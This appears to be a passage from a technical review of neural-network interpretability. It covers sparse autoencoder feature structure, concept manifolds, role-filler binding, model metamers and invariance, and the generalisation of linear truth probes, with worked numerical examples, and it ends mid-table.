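Features that are rarely active together may also have something in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn all nine combinations and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they carry no new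 information. The "blue square" and "blue circle" features are never active for the same object, but both of their directions contain the network's direction for blue.

To find such parts, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature's direction as a sum of a few parts. The first SAE had 49,152 features from one layer of GPT-2, so the meta-SAE had 49,152 training examples. It learned 2,304 parts and used about four per feature. These are some of the results, with the parts paraphrased from a language model's descriptions:

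| Feature | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists and their work; fame; astronomy; German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | playing sport; an initial R; Ireland; sports leagues |
| Android | mobile phones; operating systems; cities in California |

On this account, two features belong together if they use the same part, and one feature can belong to several groups. One part could group "Einstein" with other scientists, and another could group it with other words that start with E. This works better for the colours and shapes than putting each feature in a single cluster, because "blue square" should be in both the blue and square groups.

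Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, and "scientist" and "German" would distinguish Einstein from most of those. A choice between Einstein and four other physicists would better test whether the list of parts is complete. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the lists of parts omit much of what distinguishes the features.

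The parts had directions similar to those of the features in an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar of those features, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that features in a large SAE often combine things that a smaller SAE represents separately.

Smaller dictionaries have the opposite problem of leaving things out. The researchers added features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls when the added feature supplies missing information and rises when it duplicates existing features, because the SAE then counts the same information twice. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the small SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were below that threshold,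 including one that was active for "make sure".

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They conclude that no dictionary size gives all three properties, since small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models, and the meta-SAE results come from GPT-2 alone.

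The less convincing parts group features that are not examples of the same thing. The directions for Android and San Francisco, for instance, may overlap because texts about technology companies mention both, and similar words tend to follow them. Superposition can also give unrelated features similar directions. Training a meta-SAE on the features of a randomly initialised network would show how many interpretable parts appear without any learned structure. Even if a part passes this test, later layers may not use it, and only an intervention can settle whether they do.

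### Nested dictionaries

A meta-SAE is used to find shared parts after the dictionary has been trained. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general features from disappearing during training. Their features come in a fixed order and are grouped into nested sets, each starting from the first feature. Training requires the smallest set to reconstruct the activation on its own, as must each larger set, up to the whole dictionary. In one version with 32,768 features, the sets contain the first 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and all 32,768.

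In a simple example, a comma, a full stop and a question mark have the activations (2, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1). The first number is common to all punctuation, and the other three identify the mark. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct all three activations perfectly with one feature per mark and no feature for punctuation in general. If the smallest nested set has room for only one feature, and that feature is active only for commas, the squared error is 0 for the comma and 5 for each of the other two marks, an average of 3.3. A general feature with the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves an error of 1 for every mark, so training favours it. Later features can then add the rest. The comma feature may be only (0, 1, 0, 0), the difference between a comma and punctuation in general, like the factor in Ruthenis's toy shop that turned "product" into "toy".

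The two methods give different kinds of hierarchy. A meta-SAE lists the parts of each feature explicitly. In a Matryoshka SAE, features at every level reconstruct the same activations, and their order doesn't show which specific features belong under which general one. The analyst has to work that out, for example by checking whether the comma feature is active only where the punctuation feature is. This check can mislead, since features for quotation marks and people's names may often be active in the same passages without one being a kind of the other.

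Another hierarchical design, the matching pursuit SAE, selects features one at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. Later features therefore refine earlier ones, at least for that input.

### When many features cover one variable

Some properties vary continuously, and a list of parts doesn't describe them well. For example, within a repeating week, Sunday night is as close to Monday morning as Monday night is to Tuesday morning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences in which one such property changed and plotted the activations at a middle layer. The days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and temperatures a line. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions,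 though they leave open whether activations fit the strict mathematical definition.

An SAE can represent a circle in several ways. A circle lies in a plane, so two features are enough if both stay active all the way round and a fixed offset keeps their values from going negative. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Alternatively, each feature can cover part of the circle, which they call tiling. Suppose that six features have directions 60° apart. The two nearest features can then reconstruct any point on the circle exactly:

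| Position on the circle | Feature at 0° | Feature at 60° | Feature at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 50° | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 70° | 0 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The feature at 60° has the same value at 50° and 70°, and is 0 for most of the circle. The six features together give the position, but no single one does. An analyst who labelled them one by one might call them "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and so on, and never notice that they all belong to one variable.

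Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, in which each input was a sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAE captured the shapes best when it was limited to about four features per input. As this limit rose, more and more redundant features were active at each point, a state they call dilution. In this state, features overlap heavily, but no small group of them accounts for the whole shape.

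They also found dilution in Llama. They trained five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and for each manifold selected features one at a time to explain as much of the variance as possible. On average, the explained variance kept rising well past the number of features that would be needed for capture. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had features for the decade and features for the final digit, which were active every ten years. So 1987 might be represented by one feature for the eighties and another for years that end in 7.

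Tiling may also explain some of the differences between SAEs described earlier, because two SAEs can divide the same circle in different places. The researchers found that features from different SAEs matched poorly when compared by direction, but that the SAEs agreed well when compared by their features' activations on points from a single manifold.

### Finding the features that cover a curve

Looking for similar directions is a poor way to find features that tile the same curve. In the six-feature example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but features on opposite sides of the circle have a similarity of −1. Features that jointly capture a circle may also be at right angles to each other.

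Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum is over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining dependence between features i and j. With only two features, J is a quarter of the natural logarithm of (both × neither) / (only the first × only the second), where each term is the number of tokens with that pattern. For two features that are each active on 100 of 1,000 tokens:

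| Tokens where both are active | J |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 |
| 10, as expected by chance | 0 |
| 50 | 0.71 |

If one feature is active on 900 of 1,000 tokens and the other on 100, both will be active on about 90 by chance. The common feature is then active on 90% of the tokens that activate the rarer one, but their coupling J is 0. With more features, the model estimates all the couplings together, so two features that are correlated only because both depend on a third should have a coupling near 0.

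A negative coupling can be as informative as a positive one. Features that capture a curve together have positive couplings, while features that each cover a separate piece of it have strongly negative ones. For example, a feature for Tuesday and a feature for Friday have a negative coupling because a day can't be both. The method therefore looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity between features on nine features, the three that best represented each of the manifolds for colours, days and temperature. Couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the three sets most clearly. Similarity of direction and the ordinary correlation of activations failed to separate them. Nine features make a small test, and these are probably easier to sort than most because they were chosen as the best representatives.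 When applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

The couplings remove only some effects of co-occurrence. Features for salt and pepper may have a strong positive coupling because recipes mention both, even if no third feature accounts for it. Features for English and Korean text may have a negative coupling because few passages contain both languages. These two features could belong to a variable for language or be unrelated detectors that happen to exclude each other, and the counts would be the same in both cases.

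The next step is therefore to check the geometry of a group's activations. If the group represents one continuous variable, they should lie close to a shape with few dimensions, and neighbouring points should have similar meanings. Bhalla and colleagues also moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. But they computed the directions of movement from the activations themselves rather than from groups of SAE features, and the experiments covered temperature, age, years, colours and days. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the model uses those five curves than that the groups found by the couplings are variables. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture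 of things.

### Roles and words

An SAE trained on sentences such as "the dog bit the man" may have a feature for each pairing of a role with a word. Suppose it has four: dog as actor, cat as actor, dog as object and cat as object. In the simplest account, each feature's direction is a role vector plus a word vector. (The vectors are not scaled to length 1, to keep the numbers simple.) Let the roles be actor = (1, 1, 0) and object = (1, −1, 0), and the words be dog = (0, 0, 1) and cat = (0, 0, −1).

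| | Dog | Cat | Average over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Object | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |

Averaging over the words recovers both role vectors exactly, because the vectors for "dog" and "cat" cancel. If they didn't cancel, each average would also include the average word vector, but the difference between the roles would still be right because that vector would be the same for both.

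This encoding fails when a sentence has two participants. For "the dog bit the cat", the features add up to (1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1) = (2, 0, 0). For "the cat bit the dog", they add up to (1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0). The two sentences have the same representation, so a network that encoded roles and words this way would lose the information about who bit whom.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks multiply the two vectors instead. Their account uses tensor product representations, an older idea for storing structure in vectors, which multiplies every number in the word vector by every number in the role vector and then adds up the results for all the pairs in a sentence. They call the word a filler and the operation binding. Let actor and dog both be (1, 1), and object and cat both be (1, −1). The four features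 are then:

| | Dog | Cat | Average over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Object | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |

The first three numbers are unchanged. The fourth depends on the combination and distinguishes the two sentences. "The dog bit the cat" is now (2, 0, 0, 2), and "the cat bit the dog" is (2, 0, 0, −2).

Averaging over words still separates the roles, but only because the vectors for "dog" and "cat" have the same first number. If they were exact opposites, every average would be zero and the analyst would find no roles. Averaging also discards the fourth number, which records who bit whom. An analyst who knows the role vectors can retrieve the word in a given role by undoing the multiplication. For the actor, this means taking half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two. The result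 is (1, 1), or "dog", for the first sentence and (1, −1), or "cat", for the second.

Zhang and McCoy tested the account on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They trained a small model to predict a network's representation of each sentence from the sentence's words and their roles. For language models, they used the activation at the full stop as the representation. The predictions explained over 90% of the variance in three models that produce sentence embeddings and over 60% in three language models, leaving up to 40% unexplained in the latter.

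They then used the learned vectors to construct an SAE with one feature for each pairing, such as "actor as subject" or "see as verb". They scored it by how often a feature was more active on a sentence that contained its pairing than on one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. For ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the constructed features scored 99.8% and those of an ordinary TopK SAE scored 72.5%. The ordinary SAE was at a disadvantage because it was trained without information about the pairings. An SAE trained with that information scored 99.99%.

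These scores show that good features can be constructed from separate roles and words, but an analyst who wants to claim that the features of an ordinary SAE break down in the same way has to test those features directly. Finding row averages isn't enough, because any four vectors arranged in a table have them, even if the vectors are unrelated. A better test is to estimate the roles and words from some of the pairings and use them to predict one that was left out, such as "cat as object". Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory experiment of this kind, in which their model generalised to pairings missing from its training data.

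However, a prediction can succeed even if the network encodes a different variable from the one proposed. In these sentences the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a network that recorded only word position would produce the same pattern. Passive sentences would separate role from position, because in "the student will be seen by the linguist" the linguist is still the one who sees but comes last.

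## Generating inputs that a network treats as the same

Matched inputs can reveal only the invariances that someone thought to test. Comparing English sentences with French ones, for example, shows only whether a feature depends on language. The alternative is to start from a unit or a layer and search for inputs that differ as much as possible while its activation stays the same. The set of all inputs that produce a given activation is called the preimage of that activation, and the unit or layer is invariant to whatever varies within it.

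Inputs that get the same final answer don't necessarily have the same representation. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, trained image networks on data in which only some categories included altered images, such as blurred ones. When there were few such categories, the networks recognised blurred images of those categories but did much worse on blurred images of the others. A representation invariant to blur would have worked for both. Most of the methods here therefore match activations rather than final answers.

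### Exciting one unit in many ways

A common way to visualise a unit is to start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. This gives a single picture of what the unit responds to, which can be misleading. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) points out that a realistic complex cell responds slightly more at one phase than at the others. The adjustments will settle on that phase, so the picture will look just like a simple cell's, even if the complex cell stays above 80% of its maximum activation at every phase.

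Their method optimises several images at once to maximise

L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's activation for image xᵢ. P(xᵢ) is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to xᵢ, so the second term discourages patterns that rarely occur in photographs. The third term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The procedure is:

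1. Start with a batch of white-noise images, each covering only the part of the picture that the unit can see.
2. Adjust the pixels to increase L, while holding each image's overall magnitude fixed so that the search can't succeed just by raising the contrast.
3. Repeat with larger and larger values of λ.
4. Keep the largest λ for which the average activation stays above 90% of the maximum.

The third term uses the smallest distance because a high average doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose that six gratings all excite a perfectly phase-invariant unit:

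| Phases | Average difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0°, three at 180° | 108° | 0° |
| 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240°, 300° | 108° | 60° |

Only the smallest difference favours the second batch, which covers the whole range.

Cadena and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated complex cell with imperfect phase invariance. With λ = 0, four of the six images ended up at the same phase, but with a suitable λ, the six phases were evenly spaced.

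They then studied VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014. For each of the 256 units they examined in its fifth convolutional layer, they could at least double the smallest distance while losing at most a tenth of the activation. For some units the increase was a hundredfold. Units in a copy of the network with random weights allowed much less variety, so most of this invariance came from training.

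The units ranged from texture detectors, which respond to a pattern wherever it falls, to shape detectors, which respond to a pattern only in a particular place but tolerate small distortions. One texture detector responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the spacing of the lines but not on their position or orientation. One shape detector responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field and tolerated changes in size and colour.

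ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs and classifies them about as accurately, had almost no phase-invariant units in the corresponding layers. So recognising objects doesn't require early units of this kind, and an invariance found in one network may not exist in another.

The method can miss invariances. Cadena and colleagues measure distance in the activations of the preceding layer, so differences that earlier layers have already discarded don't add to the distance. The natural-image model steers the search away from unnatural variations, even those the unit ignores. The search also covers only inputs that excite the unit strongly, and a unit may be less invariant when it is weakly active.

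### Resampling what a layer discards

A whole layer's activation z for an image keeps some information about the image and discards the rest. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) separates the two parts and then varies the discarded one.

1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. The code contains nearly everything in the image, including what the layer discards.
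2. Train an invertible network t, one that can run exactly backwards, to convert the code into a vector v when given z.
3. During this training, push v to follow the same normal distribution whatever z is. Then v contains only what z leaves open.
4. Keep z, draw a new v at random, run t backwards to get a new code, and turn the code into an image.

Apart from a constant, the loss for each image in step 3 is ½‖v‖² − log |det J|, where J is the matrix of t's derivatives with respect to the code. The first term pulls v towards zero, and the second stops t from mapping every code to the same point.

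Properties that tend to occur together cause a problem here. Suppose each face has an age a and a hair greyness b, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the layer records only a. In the training photographs, b equals 0.8a plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.6. The network t can then learn v = (b − 0.8a) / 0.6. A face with a = 1 and b = 1.4 has v = 1. Drawing v = −1 instead gives b = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, a face of the same age with less grey hair.

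Over many draws, however, about nine in ten of these faces will have greyer hair than average, because b is centred on 0.8. A viewer might conclude that the layer records grey hair, although it ignores hair. The method can hide an invariance because it shows only variations that are plausible given what the layer keeps.

Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network. The variety among the resampled images grew roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers were less sensitive to the direction a person was facing. Glasses stayed in the resampled images at every layer, which the researchers took as evidence that FaceNet uses them to identify people. But the images would also keep the glasses if FaceNet recorded only something that tends to go with them, such as age.

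A second experiment tested this more directly by changing one attribute of a face at a time and measuring how far FaceNet's final representation moved. Changing the glasses moved it by 1.00 on average and changing the gender by 1.06, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for beard, smile, hair colour and age. FaceNet therefore seems somewhat more sensitive to glasses than to most of the other attributes.

### Model metamers

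Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths, called metamers, can look identical because human colour vision relies on only three types of sensor. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated the equivalent for artificial networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded the activations A that a natural image produced at one stage of a network. They then started from white noise and, with the network's weights fixed, adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ is the adjusted image's activations at the same stage. Two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, because later stages receive only that stage's output, but they may differ at earlier stages.

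The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for success. The metamer's activations had to be more similar to the original's, by three different measures, than those of any of a million random pairs of training images were to each other. The network also had to assign the metamer to the same category as the original.

In the main vision experiments, about 20 people per experiment saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people categorized 89% of natural images correctly. For all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, people recognized fewer metamers from each successive stage, and their accuracy was close to guessing by the last stages. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as reliably as the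 original photographs. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people picked the word they heard from 793 options.

The researchers then tried several changes to the networks:

| Change | Human recognition of late-stage metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still close to guessing |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training on images with random perturbations | Little or no improvement |
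| Training on adversarial perturbations | Much better, but worse than for natural images |
| Filtering the image before each reduction in resolution | Better at middle stages, little change at the last |

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change to an image, designed to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training adds images changed this way to the training data with their correct labels.

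Resistance to these perturbations doesn't itself seem to make metamers recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of the network AlexNet were equally resistant, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often than those of the other.

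A network can also pass the test without having learned anything. If a layer copies the image, its only metamer is that image, which people will recognise. The test is therefore informative mainly when a network fails it.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. In both vision networks (219 stages) and speech networks (144 stages), the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

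If recognising dogs required a particular invariance, any network that was good at recognising dogs should have it. When only one network classifies an image as a dog, the classification must therefore depend on an invariance specific to that network. Much of the invariance in late layers appears to be specific to one network in this way. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, which suggests that it removes some of these invariances.

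People might also have individual invariances. Researchers can't check this as they can with networks, because generating a metamer requires access to the system's internal activations. The main reason to think such invariances are avoidable is that changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

An analyst who finds a surprising invariance can run the generated inputs through a second network that does the same task. If the second network also treats them as the same, the invariance is a better candidate for a higher-level representation of something in the world.

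*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds this comparison into the search by matching the activations of several networks at once. The resulting images are more natural and recognisable, even when generated from late layers. The paper also extends the analysis to a vision transformer. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process graphs instead of images.

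### What the optimiser and the prior contribute

The images that a search returns are a small and uneven sample of the preimage. Suppose that a unit outputs x₁ + x₂, the sum of two pixels, and that the target is 2. Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 is a metamer. Gradient descent changes both pixels by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them never changes. A smoothness prior, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, changes the result:

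| Starting point | Without a prior | With a smoothness prior |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −3) | (4, −2) | (1, 1) |

Without the prior, the difference between the pixels comes entirely from the starting noise. This helps explain why many late-stage metamers look like noise, since the optimiser leaves in place any noise that doesn't affect the match. Such an image is still good evidence that the network is invariant to that noise, but other metamers of the same photograph may look quite different. With the prior, every search gives the same result, so the results don't show that the unit is invariant to the difference between the pixels.

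Feather and colleagues found that a smoothness prior made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did, and tended to make the activations match less well. At one early stage, only 2 of 400 metamers met the conditions for success under the strongest version of the prior. When a regularised search produces natural-looking images, an analyst therefore can't tell how much of their naturalness comes from the network.

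The optimiser can also fail to find metamers that exist. A unit that sets negative values to zero has a derivative of zero when its input is negative, so it gives the search no direction to move in. Because noise left many units in this state, the researchers altered the derivative at the matched layer so the search could continue.

If two inputs' activations are matched too loosely, the network can appear to have an invariance it lacks. The remaining difference may be small by the chosen measure but still affect later layers. Requiring the network to put both inputs in the same category helps, but it wouldn't catch a difference in something other than category.

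### Using human feedback to explore metamers

Feather and colleagues generated images from a network and then asked people about them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a photograph and changes it gradually until a person notices. The method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, takes the directions of change from a network and uses human responses to determine how far to go in each.

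The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of filters tends to respond at the same places in an image, at an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These statistics describe texture but not position. The researchers then used independent component analysis to find the main ways in which the statistics vary across 1,000 photographs, and kept three components per layer.

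In each trial, a participant saw the original photograph and a changed version in random order, then saw one of them again and said which one it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and a mistake made it larger. This procedure converges on the size of change that people detect about 71% of the time. Eight people completed 1,350 trials each, with new images generated as they went.

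People were least sensitive to changes in the early layer's features. At the point where people began to notice a difference, the images for the early layer had changed the most by all four measures of image similarity. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing does.

This result is compatible with the metamer experiments, in which the late stages did worst, because the experiments measure different failures. Late-stage metamers show that a network discards differences that people rely on, while MAME's early-layer result shows that people miss differences that the network represents. An early layer can keep more detail than people notice, which makes its metamers easy to recognise. The tasks also differed, since people had to name an object in one and spot any visible change in the other.

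The comparison between layers needs some caution because a network without noise responds to any change, however small, and so has no threshold to compare with the human one. Kamao and colleagues also suggest that sensitivity to low-level features may depend more on the particular image, in which case directions averaged over many photographs would suit the early layer less well. Their nine components cover only a small part of what people might fail to notice.

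### Excessive invariance

A layer is excessively invariant if it gives the same representation to inputs that a person would put in different classes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that is invertible from end to end. Its final output has as many numbers as the input image. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the predicted class.

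This makes it easy to construct metamers without gradual optimisation. The researchers took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. They could combine the scores for one kind of object with a picture of almost anything else in this way. The classifier's accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks of the time, with an error rate of 29.5%. A gradient-based search found the same problem in an ordinary ResNet-152.

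Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for scores that carry information about the class, but not for using every feature that identifies it. Suppose the training images show cats and dogs in equal numbers, and shape and texture each identify the class perfectly. Scores that depend only on texture carry the full 1 bit of information about the class, so training does not reward using shape as well. A network that uses only texture will classify an animal with a cat's texture and a dog's shape as a cat.

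To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about shape into the scores too.

Ordinary adversarial examples are the reverse failure:

| | Network's answer | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Changes | Stays the same |
| Excessive invariance | Stays the same | Changes |

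A single linear unit can fail in both ways. Suppose it takes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with half the weights +0.1 and half −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the output by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Raising every pixel by 1, a hundred times as much, leaves the output unchanged because the weights sum to zero.

Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. If training forces a network to give the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a photograph, the network will be wrong about any of those images that a person would put in a different class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to this kind of error than undefended ones. *Fundamental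 Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small changes that altered the class according to human labellers, even though the networks' answers provably stayed the same.

Adversarial training made metamers more human-like in experiments by Feather and colleagues, so its effect depends on which images one searches. Their search started from noise and could end anywhere in the space of images, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes of class very close to real images. Adversarial training could plausibly reduce peculiar invariances in the first case while adding excessive ones in the second.

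### Language models

Text is harder to search than images because words can't change by small amounts. An early attempt, *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), used optimisation to find five-word sequences that strongly activated individual neurons. One neuron responded to words about both horse racing and motorbike racing, but the passages that activated it most in a collection of ordinary text were only about horses.

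Exact metamers of a language model's full hidden state may not exist. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, a transformer language model gives different texts different hidden states, and that training preserves this. They also found no two texts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on this result to study how to reconstruct GPT-2's input by gradient descent, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output probabilities.

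So "the cat is asleep" and "le chat dort" never have exactly the same final hidden state. They could still share a representation of their meaning, because the result concerns the whole vector. The two vectors could have the same component along one direction, and some of their differences may be too small for the rest of the model to use.

The closest counterpart to metamers for language models is a set of inputs with nearly the same activation. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) define the preimage of an activation z as every input x whose activation f(x), at a chosen point in the network, is within distance ε of z. They train a second language model, the decoder, to write inputs that would produce a given activation. They add noise and randomness to make its outputs more varied, then run each output through the original network to check that its activation is within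 ε of z.

Their clearest example is a small transformer trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. The researchers examined an input in which the letter was g and the count was 3:

| Where they took the activation | What the inputs within ε had in common |
|---|---|
| At the letter, before the first layer's final step | The letter g, with a count of 3 or 4 |
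| At the letter, after that step | The letter g and a count of 3 |
| At the colon, in the next layer | A count of 3, with different letters |

The activation at the colon is therefore a higher-level representation of the count. Nobody had to prepare matched inputs with different letters to find it. Patching experiments confirmed that the count reaches the answer through this activation.

Huang and colleagues also studied GPT-2 on unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The next word should be "Mary". For one attention head, every generated input within ε had the same name in Mary's place, so the head's output represents that name.

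The choice of ε can create or hide an invariance. In the first row of the table, a slightly smaller ε might separate counts of 3 and 4, and a much larger one would merge more counts. The researchers chose values that let them read coherent concepts from the results, which makes coherent findings more likely. The decoder can also miss whole groups of inputs, making the activation seem to contain more information than it does. To check for this, the researchers listed all the relevant inputs in one case study. In others, they wrote counterexamples by hand, and these always fell outside ε.

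The decoder's training data sets a more basic limit. In the GPT-2 study, the decoder was trained only on sentences of the "Mary and John" type, so its samples can't show what the same head ignores in other kinds of text.

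## Testing whether a probe carries over to new conditions

An analyst who already has a property in mind, such as whether a sentence is true, can try to read it from the activations directly. The simplest classifier for this is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common form:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

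The probe computes w · (h − μ), where h is the activation for one sentence, μ is the average activation in the training data, and w is a vector of weights. This means multiplying w and h − μ entry by entry and adding up the products. The probe labels the sentence true when the sum is positive. Training sets w to the values that make the correct labels most probable. A version that takes less compute, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. In both versions, w is a direction in activation space.

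If a probe is accurate on new sentences of the kind it was trained on, its direction separates true from false for that kind. The network may encode truth differently in sentences about cities and sentences about animals, so a probe's accuracy on cities doesn't show whether it will work for animals. Training one probe on both kinds doesn't show whether they share a code either.

### Four points in two layouts

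Suppose a layer has two units, and that conditions A and B are sentences about cities and about animals. Here are two ways the layer could encode truth:

| Layout | True in A | False in A | True in B | False in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Shared direction | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |

In the first layout, training a probe on both conditions gives w = (1, 1), which classifies every point correctly, with outputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training on A alone gives w = (1, 0), which outputs 0 for both points in B, so the probe performs at chance there. In the second layout, the same w = (1, 0) outputs 1 and −1 in B as well, because the second unit distinguishes the two conditions without affecting how the probe classifies truth.

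Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem with the first layout. If a hundred conditions each have their own truth direction, all at right angles to each other, the sum of those directions still separates true from false in every condition. A probe trained on all the conditions can therefore succeed even if their truth directions have nothing in common.

### Cross-condition generalisation and parallelism

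Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, used two measures that distinguish these layouts. Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the average accuracy of a probe on conditions left out of its training. With K ways of choosing what to leave out:

CCGP = (1/K) Σ (accuracy on held-out set k of a probe trained on the rest)

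The parallelism score needs no probe. For each condition c, let v_c be the average activation for true items minus the average for false ones. The score is the average cosine similarity over pairs of conditions:

PS = average of (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖)

With separate directions, the two vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the score is 0. With a shared direction, both are (2, 0) and the score is 1. A third layout is the same as the shared one but with B's true and false points swapped, which changes B's vector to (−2, 0).

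| Layout | Best probe trained on both | CCGP | Parallelism score |
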